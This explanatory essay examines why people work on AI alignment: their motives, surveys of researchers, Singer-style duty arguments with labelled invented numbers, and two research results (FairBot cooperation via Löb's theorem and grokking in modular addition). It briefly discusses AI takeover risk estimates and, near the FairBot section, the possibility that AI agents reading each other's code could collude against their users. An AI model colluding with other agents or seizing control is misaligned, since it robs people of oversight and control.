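# Duty and Curiosity in AI Alignment Research: Why People Do It and How Their Motives Shape the Field

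## What is the disagreement about?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the work's growth into a formal field to the mid-2010s. Much of the early writing came from two overlapping groups, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most for a given amount of effort or money) and the rationalist community (the network around the web forum LessWrong). Many people in the field believe that future AI systems pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many also find the problems absorbing, and some would work on them even if the danger were small. People in the field disagree about how concern about the danger and fascination with the problems relate,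 and about which should drive the work.

### The field and its size

"AI safety" is a wider term than "alignment". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, counts theoretical work on alignment as one part of AI safety, along with technical subjects such as adversarial robustness (how well a system performs on inputs designed to make it fail). Most headcounts and surveys cover AI safety as a whole, so they include some people who do not work on alignment in the strict sense.

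Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. It differs from alignment research in aim but often shares its methods, so the two are hard to separate. Irpan (2024), in *Switching to AI Safety*, an essay about leaving robotics for the safety team at Google DeepMind, lists familiar examples of safety research that advanced capabilities. People with safety motives worked out the scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve with more data and computing power, and those laws are now central to the strongest models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, led to ChatGPT. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a harsher critic, Dai, who says the profit motive often turns company alignment work into "product development in disguise". Two people can run the same experiment, one to make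 a model safer and the other to make it sell. Outsiders can only guess which motive is at work, which is probably one reason motives get so much attention in this debate.

Companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and university groups all do alignment research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The total of 1,100 compares with an estimated 400 in 2022. These numbers are rough. They come from a list of known organisations and a guess at the safety staff of each, so they miss academics who work on alignment part-time without calling it that. They also seem low for some listed organisations. The list has 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a commenter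 put the safety team there at more than 40. The figure of 600 is therefore better read as a minimum. Technical staff have grown by about 21% a year, while another commenter, using company headcounts and the number of machine learning papers, guessed that capabilities research grows by 30 to 40%. If that guess is roughly right, alignment's share of AI research is shrinking.

### Three questions in one

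People who are asked why they work on alignment may answer any of three questions. The first is about value, and asks what makes the research worth anyone's time. The second is about reasons, and asks what reason a particular person has to do it, given their skills and alternatives. The third is about motive, and asks the psychological question of what in fact gets that person to do the work and keep doing it.

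People usually say that alignment research is valuable because AI is dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. On that view, most of the research's value comes from systems that nobody has built yet. But a person can accept all of this and still have no particular reason to do alignment research. A specialist in wheat genetics, for example, may agree that alignment matters enormously and still do more good by working on wheat.

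Irpan's essay separates the three questions better than most. On value, Irpan once combined estimates, such as how likely transformative AI is and how likely it is to seek power, into a chance of about 2% that AI would wreck everything, and thinks that risk deserves attention. Irpan's reasons for doing the work are personal: eight years in robotics, experience with learning agents that should carry over, and a field that now has plenty of non-theoretical work. On motive, Irpan writes, "I'm not sitting here crunching the numbers of my expected utility." Irpan finds the problem of how to create agents that choose good actions interesting.

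Other people combine the answers differently. *Pausing for what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the danger as the answer to every question. Another post there is titled *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety even though I'm intellectually convinced that it's important*. The last row of the table is an invented case.

| | What makes the work valuable? | What gives this person reason to do it? | What moves them? |
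|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | A small but real chance of disaster | Skills that carry over from robotics | Interest in the problem |
| Writer of *Pausing for what* | Humanity's potential, which AI could end | A belief that AI is the biggest threat to it | A sense of mission |
| Speaker in *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety* | The importance of AI safety | The same conviction | Little, so far |
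| A sceptic about the danger who studies neural networks | Knowledge of how the networks compute | A talent for it | Curiosity |

Arguments go wrong when they slide from one column to another. Suppose that curiosity moves all the best alignment researchers. The danger could still be the whole of what makes their results valuable. Or suppose that somebody is obliged to work on alignment. It does not follow that a feeling of obligation will help them think. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, lists the chance of a significant contribution and the "intellectually challenging and interesting work" one after the other as advantages of the career. For a careers guide that is fair enough, since a reader can want both. The dispute starts when the two pull apart, and then people take roughly these positions:

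- The stakes are so high that people who can help ought to, and that obligation should drive the work.
- Alignment is a research problem worth solving for its own sake, and needs no emergency to justify it.
- The danger gives the work its value and curiosity makes it go well, which is roughly the line that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment nonprofit, took in its essay "Embedded Curiosities".
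- Curiosity left alone drifts towards whatever is tractable or fun, so concern for the outcome has to choose the problems.
- Motives are mostly beside the point, and one should look at what people do.

Irpan leans towards the last of these, at least where outsiders accuse safety researchers of insincerity. Irpan argues that nobody can refute such a charge when it is made, and that it can only be "judged by the actions you take afterwards".

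### What people say moves them

People report more motives for working on alignment than duty (believing one ought to, for the sake of others) and interest (finding the problem itself absorbing). A forum thread, *People working on x risks what emotionally motivates you*, opened with three suggestions: curiosity, deeply felt consequences, and social motives such as status or the pleasure of working in a group. Self-preservation and pay are also motives.

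*Pausing for what* is a clear example of duty as a motive. It calls making sure that AI does not kill everyone "a big part of my mission in life". Curiosity is also part of the motive, because the paper gives the most weight to preserving humanity's chance to find out the nature of the universe.

Alex Turner, one of ten researchers interviewed around 2022 for *What is it like doing AI safety work*, is an example of someone motivated by interest. Turner's favourite part of the job is the moment of working out how to prove something interesting, but Turner also enjoys the work leading up to it, saying "the process of attacking it is really fun."

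Self-preservation can motivate the same work as altruism. *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety* argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) arrives within your lifetime, it will benefit or harm everyone, including you, so the usual trade-off between your own interests and other people's disappears. One respondent in the forum thread gave a stranger version of this argument. They worried mainly about "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and described this concern as a form of "extreme longtermist self-interest". The respondent thought that some kind of afterlife might exist, and that donating and spreading the word now might lower the odds of a very bad one.

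The frankest answer about status came from a respondent in the same thread, who put their motivation at 5% internalised consequences, 45% intellectual curiosity and 50% status, then added, "I'm sort of joking." More believably, the same person said that they think the research is important in the grand scheme, but that day to day they do it because they have decided to. Every once in a while their motivation drops away and they have to remind themselves what is at stake.

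Nobody in the thread says they work for the money, but well-paid people seldom admit this in public. They may be franker off the record. Qureshi, summarising Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews with researchers at the leading AI companies, mentions real optimism for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and fear of a "permanent underclass". That fear is at least partly about which side of an economic divide one ends up on. However, Sun interviewed people who build frontier AI in general, not alignment researchers specifically.

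Belonging is hard to separate from status. When the respondent who gave percentages runs out of motivation, one thing that helps is that "some Very Important People I Respect tell me this is important". *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community in which web forums, career advice and research sustain one another, and the approval of respected people presumably matters a lot there. But people can do the work without joining the community. Irpan has no LessWrong account and likes wading into the safety community "but not diving into" it.

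All of this shows that the motives exist but not how common they are, because people who answer a forum thread about their emotions are self-selected.

### What the surveys measured

The fullest survey of alignment researchers themselves is reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), by staff at AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment programme. About 125 people responded in spring 2024, nearly all through a post on LessWrong, so the survey covers only part of the profession. Most respondents were under 30, 84% were men, about 40% had spent two or more years in the field, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The donations it lists total $3,720, or 93 payments, so some respondents may not have qualified, but Berg and colleagues report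 that stricter exclusion rules made no statistical difference to their main results.

The questionnaire first asked about respondents' backgrounds. It then used standard psychological scales to measure their personality, moral values, appetite for risk and patience. Finally, it asked how far they agreed with a series of statements about the field, and how far they thought their colleagues would agree.

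The respondents scored higher than the general public on neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotion), openness to new ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the widest gap on neuroticism. The public's scores came from the paper that validated the personality scales, so part of the gap may reflect the age and education of people who do technical research of any kind. On moral values, the respondents scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, and their liberty scores were spread around the middle. More than 70% showed extremely little preference for money now over more money later, and fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but most rejected the idea that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive.

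Berg and colleagues come close to inferring a duty motive from the compassion scores. They think a wish to prevent catastrophe likely explains the compassion, and suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not test either, because they report no survey question about why anyone does the work. A compassionate person can work on a proof because they enjoy it, and the high openness scores would fit an interest motive just as well as the compassion scores fit a duty motive.

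The closest thing to direct evidence is a free-text survey question about what the typical alignment researcher is like. A language model's summary of the answers mentions "pragmatic altruism" and "ambition with intrinsic motivation", which means doing a task because the task itself is rewarding. These are impressions of colleagues, which the same survey gives reason to distrust. Respondents overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community values high intelligence, and they wrongly expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible.

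More recent surveys have covered other topics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, about what they believed about the risks and which arguments changed their views. In the newest survey, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to find out why so few of them run studies on human subjects. One interviewee mentioned the moral conscience of AI researchers in connection with harms to society, which is about as close as the survey comes to researchers' motives.

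Interviews give more direct evidence, but from few people. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, nine of the ten researchers named their favourite parts of the job. Eight of them chose things like quick feedback from experiments, mornings at a whiteboard, good-looking figures and lunch with interesting people. Only Justin Shovelain mentioned the good the work does, "a deed well done for the world", and he put it alongside the pleasure of "resolving mysteries". The interviewers had asked about day-to-day work, and people who took the job out of duty might still name its everyday pleasures, so the answers do not show how much duty matters to these researchers. They do suggest that any researchers who chose the field for its importance do not spend much of the working day savouring that importance.

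One project addresses researchers' motives directly. *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers* recruits interviewees for a Boston College doctoral dissertation on how these researchers find meaning and motivation while facing doomerism, a lack of feedback and strained work-life balance. No results from it seem to be public. No one appears to have asked a representative sample of alignment researchers why they entered the field, how much duty, interest, money and companionship each motivate them now, or whether that mix changes over a career. No published study seems to have compared researchers' motives with the quality of their work, which is the comparison most needed to resolve the dispute.

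## Is anyone morally obliged to work on alignment?

The case for a duty to do alignment research has the same shape as a well-known argument about famine. In 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries who gave little or nothing to help them were acting wrongly, and compared the situation to a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a child's life. Carried over to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

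1. A failure to align powerful AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless.
2. Alignment research can make that failure less likely.
3. Some people have the skills to do the research well.
4. Doing it would cost them a moderate amount.
5. People who can help to prevent something terrible at moderate cost ought to do so.

If all this is true, those people ought to do alignment research.

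Singer gave the moral principle in two strengths. The strong version is that we ought to prevent bad things unless we would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. The moderate version is that we ought to prevent very bad things unless we would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Both require saving the child in the pond, but they differ over careers. A marine biologist who loves the work would lose something morally significant by giving it up. The moderate version therefore permits the biologist to stay, but the strong version does not, because the loss is hardly comparable to human extinction. Singer thought the strong version correct and applied it to people's work as well as their money, arguing that, given the state of the world, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering".

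### How large are the stakes?

The biggest numbers come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has around 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the region could hold 10^23 people, and every second of delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom argued that avoiding extinction still matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If humanity has a billion years to lose, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, a hundredth of that time. For standard utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three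 and four".

Many people do not think that a possible person who never comes to exist has lost anything. On this view, which Bostrom also considered, we mainly owe things to people who exist or will exist. Extinction is then bad because it cuts short the lives under way, by perhaps 40 years each for the six billion people alive when he wrote. That makes it comparable to world poverty and disease, so reducing the risk is very important but does not override everything else, and where a person should work depends on what that person is best placed to do. This much smaller claim is enough for the duty argument. Eight billion deaths are terrible enough for Singer's principle to apply, whatever one thinks about possible people in the Virgo Supercluster.

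Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a well-known book on existential risk, also gives reasons for reducing that risk that have little to do with totalling wellbeing. One is that we owe a debt to earlier generations, who built up what we have and trusted us to pass it on. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the following century.

Some researchers now talk about much shorter periods. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and heads the Alignment Research Center, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. A takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would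 die in one, and that even if they survived, humans would no longer decide their own future. A week later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

Much of the short-term worry about AI depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that progress accelerates even without more computing power. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even so, the two agreed that the world needs a plan and does not have one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally.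 In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The psychologist Steven Pinker is also sceptical. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he argues against the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three.

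Nobody has measured these probabilities, and a person choosing a career cannot wait until somebody does, so it helps to know how much the argument depends on them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a programmer can either spend ten years on alignment research or spend them in a better-paid job and give the extra salary to charity. The numbers in this example are made up.

This estimate assumes a population of 8 billion, leaves out future generations, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%. It also assumes that a thousand alignment researchers together remove a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point, so the average researcher lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The programmer arrives late, when others have taken the best projects, and achieves a tenth of the average, or 1 in a million. That is equivalent to 8,000 lives saved in expectation, while the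 charitable donations would save 40.

The research then saves, in expectation, 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives, or 200 times as many as the donations. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1% and the field still removes a tenth of it, the programmer saves 80 lives in expectation and should still choose research. The two options save the same number of lives in expectation when the risk is 0.05%. Erdil and Christiano could therefore both recommend research even if their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of ten.

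But the work may also do harm. Richard Ngo, for one, has argued that alignment work has sped up capabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the programmer's work helps, and let *h* be the size of the harm if it backfires, as a multiple of the benefit if it helps. Then

expected lives saved = 8,000 × [*p* − (1 − *p*) × *h*]

| Chance that the work helps | Harm as large as the benefit (*h* = 1) | Harm twice as large (*h* = 2) |
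|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,400 saved | 5,600 saved |
| 60% | 1,600 saved | 1,600 lost |
| 50% | 0 | 4,000 lost |

When harm and benefit are the same size, research beats the donations once *p* passes 50.25%. This means a programmer should go into alignment if they are 51% confident that their research would help but stay well away if they are only 49% confident, and nobody can judge the effect of their own future research that finely.

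Counting future generations, as Bostrom does, multiplies the lives lost if alignment work backfires by as much as the lives saved if it succeeds, so it raises the stakes without showing whether to do the work. The argument for a duty can therefore hold even if we are quite sceptical about how dangerous AI is, but not if we are more than slightly unsure whether a given person's work makes it safer or more dangerous. Someone who honestly cannot tell probably has no duty to do that work, but they may have a duty to find out more or to look for a project that is less likely to backfire.

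### How much can morality ask?

People often object that Singer's principle is too demanding. Galef (2017), in *Are you motivated by obligation, or opportunity?*, explains that by the logic of the pond, people must keep giving until they suffer as much as those they help, or at least until they damage their ability to earn more to give away. Many people think this refutes the argument, but Singer accepted the conclusion and thought it counted against our ordinary standards. The only reason to give less was practical, since people who wear themselves out get less done.

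Money is a small part of what people give up when they change careers. The philosopher Lichtenberg, writing about whether there are limits to what morality can demand, counts time and forgone opportunities among the most significant sacrifices. By that measure, the sacrifice required to work on alignment varies enormously. A machine learning graduate with two job offers may only have to accept a somewhat lower salary for work that is just as interesting. A 45-year-old surgeon with children would have to retrain for years and perhaps move to another country, with no guarantee of a job at the end. Some people also experience guilt and exhaustion.

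The moderate principle makes the demand easier to meet, but Singer conceded that it also lets people avoid the duty too easily. He did so in a postscript to the essay, responding to the philosopher John Arthur, who had pointed out that the duty depends entirely on what counts as morally significant. The marine biologist avoids the duty in this way, which to my mind is not disgraceful by common-sense standards.

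Perhaps, then, alignment research is like giving a kidney to a stranger, which is admirable but not obligatory. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Singer denied that famine relief is one of them. He argued that societies enforce the duties that make living together tolerable, and that helping outsiders is not among these. This may explain where people draw the line between duty and charity, but it does not justify drawing it there.

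Theron Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue* draws the line more carefully. According to Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, the book relies on a distinction between requiring reasons and permitting reasons. The drowning child's life is a requiring reason, which can make it wrong to walk past. A serious risk to your own life is a permitting reason, which can make it acceptable to stay on the bank without making it wrong to jump in. Someone can therefore agree that the stakes in AI are vast and still hold that a family or a vocation permits a person to do something else, though a slightly nicer office would not. Sinclair doubts that Pummer can defend effective altruism this way without taking on controversial commitments in moral theory.

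### Why this work, and why me?

A duty to help others may still leave people free to choose how. Kant called duties of this kind imperfect, and a nurse in a rural clinic seems to fulfil one. The philosophical essay *On the money* gives the example of a neighbour's child raising money for a charity that is not among the most cost-effective. It would seem churlish to refuse £5 because the money could do more good elsewhere.

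Some philosophers argue, however, that people who do choose to help must help as much as they can. Suppose a rescue is so dangerous that you may refuse to attempt it. If you attempt it anyway, and could save two people as easily as one, it seems wrong to save only one. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects that this reasoning treats doing the most good as the default, and requires people to justify any other choice by pointing to the sacrifice they would otherwise have to make. Someone who rejects that default doesn't need such a justification for becoming a nurse. The rescue case does seem relevant to people already in the field, though. An alignment researcher who could take up a much more useful project at no extra sacrifice, and has no reason to prefer the present one, closely resembles the rescuer who saves only one person.

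Even if humanity ought to make AI safe, it doesn't follow that a particular graduate student ought to help. Singer's reply is that a child drowning in a pond has just as strong a claim on you when other people are standing around doing nothing. Singer also answered a cleverer version of the objection, that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much. Not everyone will give £5, and what you ought to do depends on what others actually do. Singer allowed that this can reduce a duty as well as increase it, since people who give later, knowing that many have already given, need only make up the shortfall. A duty to do alignment research should likewise shrink as capable people fill the field, but with something like 600 technical staff, the field is not yet full.

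Nobody pushed the child into Singer's pond, whereas AI companies are creating the danger that alignment researchers try to reduce. Governments could restrain those companies, so it seems fair to ask more of both than of a bystander. If they refuse, the danger remains, and the bystander still has to decide what to do. Singer answered a similar objection about population growth by saying that if population control was the best way to prevent famine in the long run, then people had a duty to support that. The same reasoning may apply to AI. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to twelve months. Anyone who agrees might do more good in computer security or politics than in alignment research. The pond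 argument supports a duty to reduce the danger, and alignment research is one way to do that.

Finally, one more researcher may make no difference. The programmer in the invented example has only a one-in-a-million chance of affecting whether humanity survives, and some people think that chances so small cannot create duties. But if ten thousand researchers all reasoned like this, they would together give up a percentage point of safety, worth 80 million lives in expectation. Replacement is a stronger reason for doubt. If the runner-up would have done the job 90% as well, the programmer contributes only the remaining 10%, and 8,000 lives become 800, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. That is still a lot more than 40. But someone who would be only the hundredth-best applicant may never get the chance to help, unlike the passer-by at the pond.

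Together, the objections limit the duty to the fairly few people who have unusual ability, have a good chance of being useful, are reasonably confident that they will not make things worse, and would not have to sacrifice much. For most others, alignment research is at most a good thing to do.

### Obligation or opportunity?

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether to think of doing good as a duty. Galef credits the names of the two camps, "obligation" and "opportunity", to a post by Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI. The obligation camp bases the duty on Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a pond. People in the opportunity camp say they have no such duty to strangers, but like helping them and look for especially promising ways to do it.

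The classic statement of the second attitude is GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (2013), by Holden Karnofsky, who left finance to co-found the charity evaluator. Karnofsky denied having made any sacrifice, saying the new work was more interesting and better for meeting people, which easily made up for the pay cut. Karnofsky also saw no conflict between passion and calculation, because the calculation was the exciting part. The more others had neglected a cause, the more appealing it became. When a commenter asked what would happen if Karnofsky woke up passionate about a soup kitchen and bored by GiveWell, Karnofsky replied that it would be a tough decision and that there was a real chance the soup kitchen would win.

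That answer shows what the opportunity view gives up. If excitement is the only reason to work on alignment, a researcher who gets bored has no reason to stay, however dangerous AI has become. Defenders of this view can reply that duty doesn't keep people at work very well either. Galef mentions burnout and anxiety, and the forum post *Moral Obligation and Moral Opportunity* warns that people tend to stop thinking for themselves when something big and frightening feels like an obligation. But Galef also points out that people wait their turn and pick up their litter largely because they would feel guilty if they didn't.

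Nate Soares, who later headed MIRI, rejects both camps. Soares's essay *Altruistic motivations* describes them, and *Excited vs obligatory altruism* quotes the reasons for rejecting them: guilt and shame are "poor motivators", but talk of an exciting opportunity "rings false" when lives are at stake. The second objection seems especially apt for people who expect AI to kill everyone they know.

Much of the debate confuses reasons with motives. *Excited vs obligatory altruism* also points out that someone can believe they are required to help and still be motivated by excitement. Galef had the impression that thoughtful groups come to see helping less as an obligation and more as an opportunity. If so, they may have learnt that enthusiasm lasts longer, or the members who felt most obliged may have burned out and left. Neither explanation affects whether those members were in fact obliged to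 help.

### What the builders owe

Members of the opportunity camp still accept some duties, such as not killing, cheating or stealing, and Galef notes that their opponents like to remind them of this. A duty not to harm people is enough to support a separate claim about people who build AI.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has long argued that safety belongs inside the field of AI. Civil engineers treat making sure a bridge stays up as part of building it, not as a separate speciality. In the same way, a system that pursues the wrong goals is badly made, and whoever made it has done the job badly.

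This duty falls on different people from Singer's. It applies to an engineer at an AI company but not to the marine biologist. It also does not depend on a risk of extinction, since an engineer would be at fault for a bridge that killed one person. Expense is a poor excuse, because a firm that cannot afford to build a safe bridge should not build one. Dai's complaint that company alignment work is often product development in disguise is weaker on this view, because the company's duty is to make its product safe.

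The main weakness of the comparison is that engineers know how to make bridges stand up, while AI developers may not know how to keep superintelligence under human control. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of achieving this. If he is right, a professional who takes the duty seriously cannot fulfill it by adding some alignment research to the project, and may have to refuse to build the system. It is also unclear how much of a company's duty passes to each employee. Someone who maintains the data pipeline presumably does not have to become an alignment researcher, but should not keep quiet about a known fault.

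### The selfish case

A person could also work on alignment to stay alive, without any moral motive. According to Wells, Christiano told the Toronto audience that for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Anyone who believes that has a strong selfish reason to want alignment research to succeed.

Wanting alignment research to succeed doesn't give a selfish person enough reason to do it. In the invented example, the programmer lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million, including the programmer's own. Someone who values their own life at $10 million should be willing to pay $10 for that. Nearly all the benefit goes to the other 8 billion people, so a purely selfish programmer would take the better-paid job and leave the research to others. The claim that self-interest and altruism coincide here therefore holds for humanity as a whole but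 for almost no individual. The exceptions are people with unusual influence, such as the head of an AI company, and people who would enjoy the research enough to choose it anyway.

Selfish people may even have reason to want AI developed faster. Bostrom noticed that if advanced technology could greatly extend life, people alive today have a lot to gain from its arriving before they die. Those who care only about present people must then weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age during the wait. A healthy 25-year-old has time to wait for safer AI, but a selfish 80-year-old might reasonably want the companies to hurry.

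## What makes alignment attractive as a research problem?

Some people would do alignment research regardless of how dangerous AI is. The usual description of the field, which makes it sound like a mixture of quality control and ethics, doesn't explain why. Two results show the appeal better. One comes from agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed reasoning, which began largely at MIRI. The other comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internals.

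### Two programs that can trust each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose you score as follows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more point by defecting. Two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each.

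Now suppose the players are computer programs, and each can read the other's source code before choosing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot can't be exploited, but it defects against a program that does the same thing in another programming language. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its choice, but if the opponent is also simulating, neither finishes.

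Barasz and colleagues therefore studied FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot either, provided that it never proves anything false. The outcome is much harder to see when two FairBots meet, because each needs a proof about the other, whose choice depends on a proof about the first. At first sight, they could just as well both defect as both cooperate.

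The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims about what a program will do, and even about what arithmetic can prove. Write □*A* for the claim that Peano arithmetic can prove *A*. Löb's theorem is then:

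> If Peano arithmetic proves □*A* → *A*, it also proves *A*.

The formula □*A* → *A* means that if *A* has a proof, *A* is true. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove this formula only when it can already prove *A*. This may be surprising, because it seems odd that a system can't prove, for every *A*, that if it proves *A*, then *A* is true.

His argument uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself and is equivalent to □*S* → *A*, or "if this sentence has a proof, then *A*". If *S* has a proof, then so does □*S* → *A*, and so does □*S*, because arithmetic can check any proof that exists. Together they prove *A*. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → □*A*. We assumed that it proves □*A* → *A*, so it also proves □*S* → *A*, which is equivalent to *S*. So *S* has a proof, and therefore so does *A*.

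Take two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages. Let *A* be "program 1 cooperates with program 2" and *B* be "program 2 cooperates with program 1".

1. Program 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so arithmetic proves □*B* → *A*. In the same way, it proves □*A* → *B*.
2. Together these give (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. Anyone who can prove "*A* and *B*" can prove each half, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
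4. Steps 3 and 2 give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. That is the condition in Löb's theorem, so arithmetic proves *A* and *B*.

The circularity that seemed to rule out a proof of cooperation therefore makes one possible, and both programs find it and cooperate. They cooperate rather than defect because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation and acts on them. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft. The mathematician Lionel Levine retells the proof in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an invitation to other mathematicians, and calls the theorem "deeply surprising".

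FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn an extra point. Barasz and colleagues fixed this weakness with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. It has to search for the second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, or it can't cooperate with itself. Some people enjoy this kind of detail a lot.

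A real program can't search for proofs forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch considered FairBots that stop searching once proofs exceed a certain length. Two of these FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough and defect if it is too low. In July 2026, Levine was using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check a list of open problems when it found a gap in Critch's published proof. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and a version of it now has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. According to Levine, nobody yet knows how high the limit has to be for a specific system.

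The journal version of Critch's proof had been in print for seven years, so probably few people were relying on its details. Some AI researchers do use the basic idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot argument in an appendix. In a rival approach, programs simulate each other but occasionally act without simulating, so that the process ends. Levine reports that its supporters consider it more robust and "less mind-bending" than Löb's theorem. That is an advantage for an engineer, but for some of the people who work on agent foundations, the mind-bending quality is presumably much of the appeal. Levine warns that if AI agents ever do read each other's code, they could also use it to collude against the people they work for.

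### A network that taught itself trigonometry

The second example, from January 2023, involves addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on part of the addition table. At first it memorised those sums and did badly on all the others. Much later, and quite abruptly, it started getting the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the network's internal workings to find out what it had learned.

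The network had learned to add by turning around a circle. On a clock, 9 o'clock is 270 degrees from the top, and five hours are another 150. That makes 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2. Rotation drops the full turns, just as taking a remainder does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the trigonometric steps the network used. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers to add, and let *ω* be an angle equal to a whole number of 113ths of a full turn.

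1. The network converts *a* into cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines them with identities from school trigonometry: cos(*ω*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*ωa*)cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*)sin(*ωb*), and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*ω*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which another identity produces from the results of step 2.

The right answer scores exactly 1, the highest value a cosine can have. With only one angle, the best wrong answer scores about 0.998, which is too close to separate reliably. The network therefore needs several angles, because a wrong answer that scores high with one scores low with another, while the right answer scores 1 with all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight.

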